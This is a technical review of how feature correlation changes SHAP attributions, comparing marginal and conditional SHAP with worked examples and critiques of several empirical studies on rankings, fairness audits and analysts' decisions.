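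Random sampling of feature orderings is a simpler explanation that also fits the numbers. Gnasso estimates the average over all orderings from 30 random ones. In his model, $x_1$ gets 8.41 when it comes before $x_2$ and 0.76 when it comes after, so the estimate depends heavily on how many of the 30 orderings put $x_1$ first. His formula appears to apply the same orderings to every row in a fold, in which case adding rows doesn't average out the imbalance. If each of the three folds has its own orderings, the imbalance adds a spread of 0.40 that the standard error leaves out. Combining this spread with the standard error gives 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43 for the three sample sizes, close to the actual 0.51, 0.46 and 0.46.

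Gnasso tested whether the number of orderings matters, but only with independent features, where the order makes no difference in a linear model. If this explanation is correct, using more orderings or drawing new ones for each row would restore much of the lost coverage. Gnasso writes that the error from sampling orderings becomes negligible when there are about as many orderings as rows.

A copula of the wrong form can also lower coverage. When low values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ tended to occur together, a pattern the Gaussian copula cannot represent, coverage was 0.80 and 0.88 for the two features. Some of this shortfall may come from the 30 orderings, because the features were again strongly dependent. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends giving the correlated features one joint score or estimating the standard error by bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on resampled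 rows.

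## How much the choice changes explanations and decisions in practice

Correlation can have a large effect on an explanation by one measure and no effect by another. Researchers have measured how unrealistic the inputs used to query the model are, how much attributions differ between methods, how far attributions are from a specified ground truth, and whether seeing them changes people's decisions.

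In the running example, where the model is $3x_1+x_2$, 83% of marginal SHAP's draws of $x_2$ are unrealistic. Switching to conditional SHAP changes the attributions from (6, 2) to (4.2, 3.8). But both methods rank $x_1$ first, so the choice makes no difference to a user who reads only the ranking.

Which method is more accurate depends on the ground truth used for comparison. Marginal SHAP did well in Janzing and colleagues' tests but badly in Aas and colleagues' simulations and Frye and colleagues' outlier experiment. Each of the three studies used a different ground truth.

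### How often marginal and conditional SHAP rank features differently

One instance doesn't show how often the two methods disagree, but for a linear model with two normal features we can calculate it. Both methods give attributions with the same sum, so they rank the features differently only when the difference between the attributions changes sign. Under conditional SHAP, Rozenfeld's formula gives a difference of

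$$\phi_1-\phi_2=(\beta_1+\rho\beta_2)x_1-(\beta_2+\rho\beta_1)x_2$$

Setting $\rho$ to 0 gives the difference under marginal SHAP. The last three columns of the table show the share of real rows in which the two methods give a different feature the largest attribution:

| Correlation | Unrealistic marginal draws when $x_1=2$ | $x_1+x_2$ | $3x_1+x_2$ | $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | 0% | 5% | 6% |
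| 0.5 | 25% | 0% | 14% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 83% | 0% | 33% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 0% | 44% | 45% |

When the coefficients are equal, correlation multiplies the difference between the two features' attributions by $1+\rho$ and never changes its sign, so the two methods always agree on the top feature, even when nearly all the hybrid inputs are unrealistic. When the coefficients differ, a correlation of 0.9 changes the top feature in about a third of rows, and a correlation of 0.2 in about one row in twenty. The methods can disagree far more on nonlinear models, as they did on $f_C$, with attributions of (5, −3) and (1, 1).

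The gap also varies between real datasets. In Olsen and Christensen's tests, marginal sampling's error score was more than seven times TabPFN's on the numerical features of the abalone data, but only 1.6 times TabPFN's on the diabetes data.

### The Bank of England staff simulation

In a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino compared feature rankings with a stated ground truth. The blog presents their views as their own, not the Bank's. They generated two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and one with correlated features. In both, the outcome was a linear combination of the features plus noise. The median absolute correlation in the correlated dataset was about 0.20, and a smaller number of pairs had stronger correlations.

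The study fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted ensemble and a neural network to each dataset. It explained each model with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. It then compared each method's ranking of the top ten features with the ranking of the coefficients that generated the data, and repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

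With independent features, the rank correlation was close to 1. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values. For comparison, if a method ranks ten features in the right order except that it puts the most important one sixth, the rank correlation is 0.82, and if it puts that feature last, the correlation is 0.45. In many runs, features among the three most important fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no true importance moved up.

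These results combine errors in the model with errors in the explanation. A model trained on correlated features may rely on $x_2$ where the true formula uses $x_1$. An explanation that reports this correctly still counts as wrong, because it is scored against the formula that generated the data, not against the model.

A cleaner test would first apply the explanation method to the formula that generated the data, so that any loss of agreement must come from the method. Applying the same method to a fitted model would then show how much the model adds to the error. Finally, explaining the fitted model with both marginal and conditional SHAP would isolate the effect of how SHAP handles correlation.

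Linear regression shows why the distinction matters. A model fitted to 50,000 rows should recover the true coefficients closely unless the noise is very large or some features are nearly redundant. If the features are on a common scale, marginal SHAP should then rank them almost perfectly, even when they are correlated.

Conditional SHAP might do worse on this test even if its estimates were perfect. For $f(x)=x_1$ and a correlation of 0.9, it gives the unused $x_2$ a larger average attribution than it would give an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.4. Cickovic and Serafino did not test conditional or causal SHAP. They write that these methods address some of the theoretical shortcomings but are largely impractical for routine use.

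The simulation also doesn't establish the paper's claim that mild correlation is enough to cause the problem. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, and half of them had correlations above about 0.20, so the most strongly correlated pairs may have caused most of the problem. A test in which every correlation was 0.20 would show whether mild correlation is enough.

### Whether attributions recover effects in the data

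*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined how business researchers use SHAP and LIME. Of the 150 papers identified that used one of the methods, 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. Typical claims were that a feature had a positive effect on the outcome or mattered more than another.

One study tested explanation methods on simulated loan applications with ten features whose effects were known. It trained a neural network that was right 86% of the time and explained the network's predictions for 100 applicants. It then compared each method's attributions with the known effects, checking their signs, the ranking of the features, and how many of the most important features the method found. SHAP was no better than random numbers at recovering the signs or the ranking.

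Much of this failure follows from what SHAP measures. In the model $3x_1+x_2$, $x_1$ has a positive coefficient, but its marginal attribution at (−2, 2) is −6. The negative sign is correct because the low $x_1$ reduced this prediction, and it looks like an error only if one expects the attribution to have the same sign as the coefficient.

Ragodos and colleagues derive the same result and suggest dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from its mean. This correction raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6, but it made the signs less accurate for two features, being married and having a cosigner. It can be unstable near the mean, where it divides by a number close to zero.

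SHAP and LIME can give poor results even when features are independent. Ragodos and colleagues generated 100 datasets with between 3 and 100 independent features. With more than 20 features, SHAP's uncorrected attributions generally had the right sign less than half the time, and LIME's had the right sign about half the time.

The fitted model was another source of error. Both methods came closer to the true effects as the loan network became more accurate. With independent features, reducing the network from 100 hidden units to two hardly changed accuracy but brought the explanations closer to the true effects. Averaging explanations over ten networks significantly improved LIME but not SHAP. This is weak support for the averaging that Caraker and colleagues recommend, though they call for at least 25 models.

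To study the effect of correlation, Ragodos and colleagues compared two versions of the loan data. In the original, the credit score depended on four other features, including missed payments and length of credit history, and married applicants were more likely to have a cosigner. In the second, all features were independent. LIME was good at finding the one, two or three most important features in the independent data but rarely or never found them in the original. Its average rank correlation was also about 0.2 higher in the independent data, and the corrected SHAP attributions were better there. In the original data, both methods almost never gave marriage the right sign.

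Some of that gap arises because the true effects changed. Ragodos and colleagues count the effect a feature has through other features, so the true effect of marriage includes its effect through having a cosigner. Marginal SHAP leaves out indirect effects by design, so it could miss the true effect as they define it even with a perfect model and no unrealistic inputs. The two versions also required separate networks, which may have learned the effects with different accuracy. The experiment shows that correlated data make it riskier to infer real effects from attributions, but it doesn't show how much of that risk comes from sampling.

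### Different models for the same patients and passengers

In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four models to identify which of 1,500 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database, had had a heart attack. The models were a decision tree, a logistic regression, a gradient-boosted ensemble and a support vector machine, and all had similar accuracy. They used ten features, most of which were correlated, including body mass index and high cholesterol.

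They report that SHAP identified the same top three features for all four models but ordered the other seven differently. Their example is body mass index, which ranks third for the boosted ensemble, seventh for the support vector machine and last for the other two models. If those positions refer to the full ranking, the models cannot all share the same top three.

LIME's explanations differed even in direction between models. For one person, alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack prediction in two models and against it in the other two. Body mass index counted towards a heart attack prediction only in the boosted ensemble.

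The differences Salih and colleagues found between the models' explanations need not be errors, since the models may rely on different features in a correlated group. They changed the model and kept the explanation method the same, so their results do not show how much the explanations depend on the way SHAP or LIME handles correlation.

Their second example used 22 features to predict whether 500 airline passengers were satisfied. SHAP ranked travel class first for two of the four models, in-flight wifi first for another and online boarding first for the last. The rank correlation between any two models, calculated from their full lists, is between 0.38 and 0.65. Part of this disagreement comes from low-ranked features, because tiny differences in their attributions can change their order.

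They also applied their own correction for correlated features, which repeatedly removes the top feature and retrains the model. For the boosted ensemble, ease of online booking rose from fifteenth to fifth. The corrected ranking has a rank correlation of 0.70 with the original, so the correction changed the ranking less than switching to any of the other models. But retraining produces a series of new models, so the corrected ranking may not describe the model in use.

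Switching explanation methods can have an effect of similar size. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Those methods differ in more than how they handle correlated features, so this figure does not measure the effect of that handling either.

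### A census comparison with almost no difference

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) directly compares marginal and conditional SHAP as part of a method for testing fairness. The method uses a model's attributions for many people to train a second model, called the inspector, to predict which of two demographic groups each person belongs to. If the inspector succeeds, the features contribute differently to predictions for the two groups.

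The inspector's success was measured by the probability that it gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. For a linear model that predicted income from US census data, this probability was 0.736438 with marginal SHAP and 0.736439 with conditional SHAP. The differences were just as small for models that predicted employment, commuting time and whether a person had moved house.

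This test could not have detected much, because both the original model and the inspector were linear. For $3x_1+x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9 and normal features, the attributions are:

| | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | $3x_1$ | $x_2$ |
| Conditional SHAP | $3.45x_1-1.35x_2$ | $2.35x_2-0.45x_1$ |

A linear inspector can reconstruct $x_1$ and $x_2$ from either row and combine them into the same score, so it can do equally well with both methods even though a user would see different attributions.

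Mougan and colleagues also compared the inspector's coefficients for the income task, which should differ if the attributions do. In the two-feature example, an inspector whose score is $x_1$ has coefficients of 0.33 and 0 with marginal SHAP, but 0.31 and 0.18 with conditional SHAP. On the census data, the coefficients differed by no more than 0.00002, except for working hours, which is listed as 0.103 in one column and −0.103 in the other. This is probably a misprint, since the listed difference is almost zero.

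Such close agreement suggests that the two sets of attributions were almost identical. That is surprising for census data, in which features such as age and marital status are correlated, and may be due to how the software estimated the conditional version. The agreement is weak evidence that the choice is unimportant. The two methods gave clearly different results for the census network that Frye and colleagues trained to avoid using sex.

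An audit can also mislead when the methods agree. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which $x_1$ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, the protected feature is $x_2=x_1^2$, and the model's output depends only on $x_1$. Knowing $x_2$ reveals the size of $x_1$ but not its sign, so the expected output stays at 0, and both methods give $x_2$ an attribution of zero for everyone. But if a lender approved scores above 1.5, half of the people with an $x_2$ of 4 would get a loan, and nobody with an $x_2$ of 1 would.

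### Whether analysts decide differently

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the type of SHAP explanation affects the people who use it. Five of the seven authors work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and the other two are at the University of Porto. Thirty-seven participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from Feedzai's payment data and four public datasets on maternal health, income and two kinds of credit.

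For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and could look at the underlying data. They usually also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions and short written reasons based on them. They decided whether the case was risky, rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The researchers randomly varied which of eight Shapley formulations produced the explanation and, for comparison, showed some cases without an explanation.

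The results in the table are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means higher odds than with no explanation, while for the clarity outcome it means higher odds than with the average explanation.

| Formulation | Source of values for absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero for every feature | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | Each feature's mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
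| Uniform | Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | Whole background rows | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | A separate draw for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | Mostly rows similar to the instance | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | Altered inputs that reach a target prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | Rows with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

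No formulation reliably improved accuracy, and none made the typical review faster. The model's errors mattered much more. Each one-unit rise in the study's measure of score error cut the odds of a correct decision by about 81%.

The study found no sign that the explanations helped, but its accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate harm or, for some formulations, a moderate benefit. For marginal SHAP, the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.53 to 1.09. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with marginal SHAP could plausibly range from 68% to 81%.

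Confidence rose most with the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations consistently increased confidence, but the estimates for marginal SHAP and the uniform version are compatible with no effect. The researchers also warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. Higher confidence without better accuracy is concerning, but direct evidence of this bias would have to show that explanations made people more likely to accept the model's mistakes.

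Marginal and conditional SHAP differed most clearly in participants' confidence. The odds of higher confidence were about 1.4 times as great with conditional SHAP, although a rough calculation from the standard errors suggests this difference is only borderline statistically significant. Participants rated the two methods almost equally clear. They rated joint-marginal explanations the clearest, even though this version breaks the most correlations.

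Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also compared the eight formulations' feature rankings using rank correlations and found groups that agreed. Marginal and joint-marginal SHAP agreed with each other, while conditional SHAP differed from both and spread credit over more features. The zero baseline differed from all three.

One common test of explanations removes features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. The marginal, joint-marginal and conditional versions all scored 0.16 on it. Across the formulations, better scores on this and similar tests were not associated with greater clarity or confidence among users, so a developer who chose a method by these scores would have had little idea how users would respond to it.

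Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the attributions so that they could produce explanations within milliseconds. For the conditional version, they computed the training targets from samples weighted by their closeness to the instance, using 100 background rows. That is few for the payment data, which had 54 features, and is another reason to be cautious about the conditional results.

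The network used to estimate conditional SHAP picked the same top feature as its slower reference calculation only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for marginal SHAP. This makes it hard to support, for the conditional version, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' claim that the formulations differ because of their definitions and not because of approximation error. The conditional results describe a fast approximation that a company might deploy, and may not hold for accurately estimated conditional values. The researchers excluded causal and manifold-restricted versions because these were too slow or required strong assumptions.

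Most participants were not fraud analysts, and for every dataset the majority reported no knowledge of the field. They also could not see differences outside the top four features in the bar chart. Professionals who know which features usually matter might notice a misleading explanation more often, or might ignore explanations altogether.

Participants can make different decisions even when their accuracy is similar. If switching from marginal to conditional SHAP corrected ten mistakes and caused ten others, accuracy would not change, but twenty people would receive a different decision. To measure this, researchers could give comparable groups of analysts the same cases, one group with marginal explanations and the other with conditional ones, and count how often their decisions differ. Cases where the two methods disagree on the top features would be the most informative.
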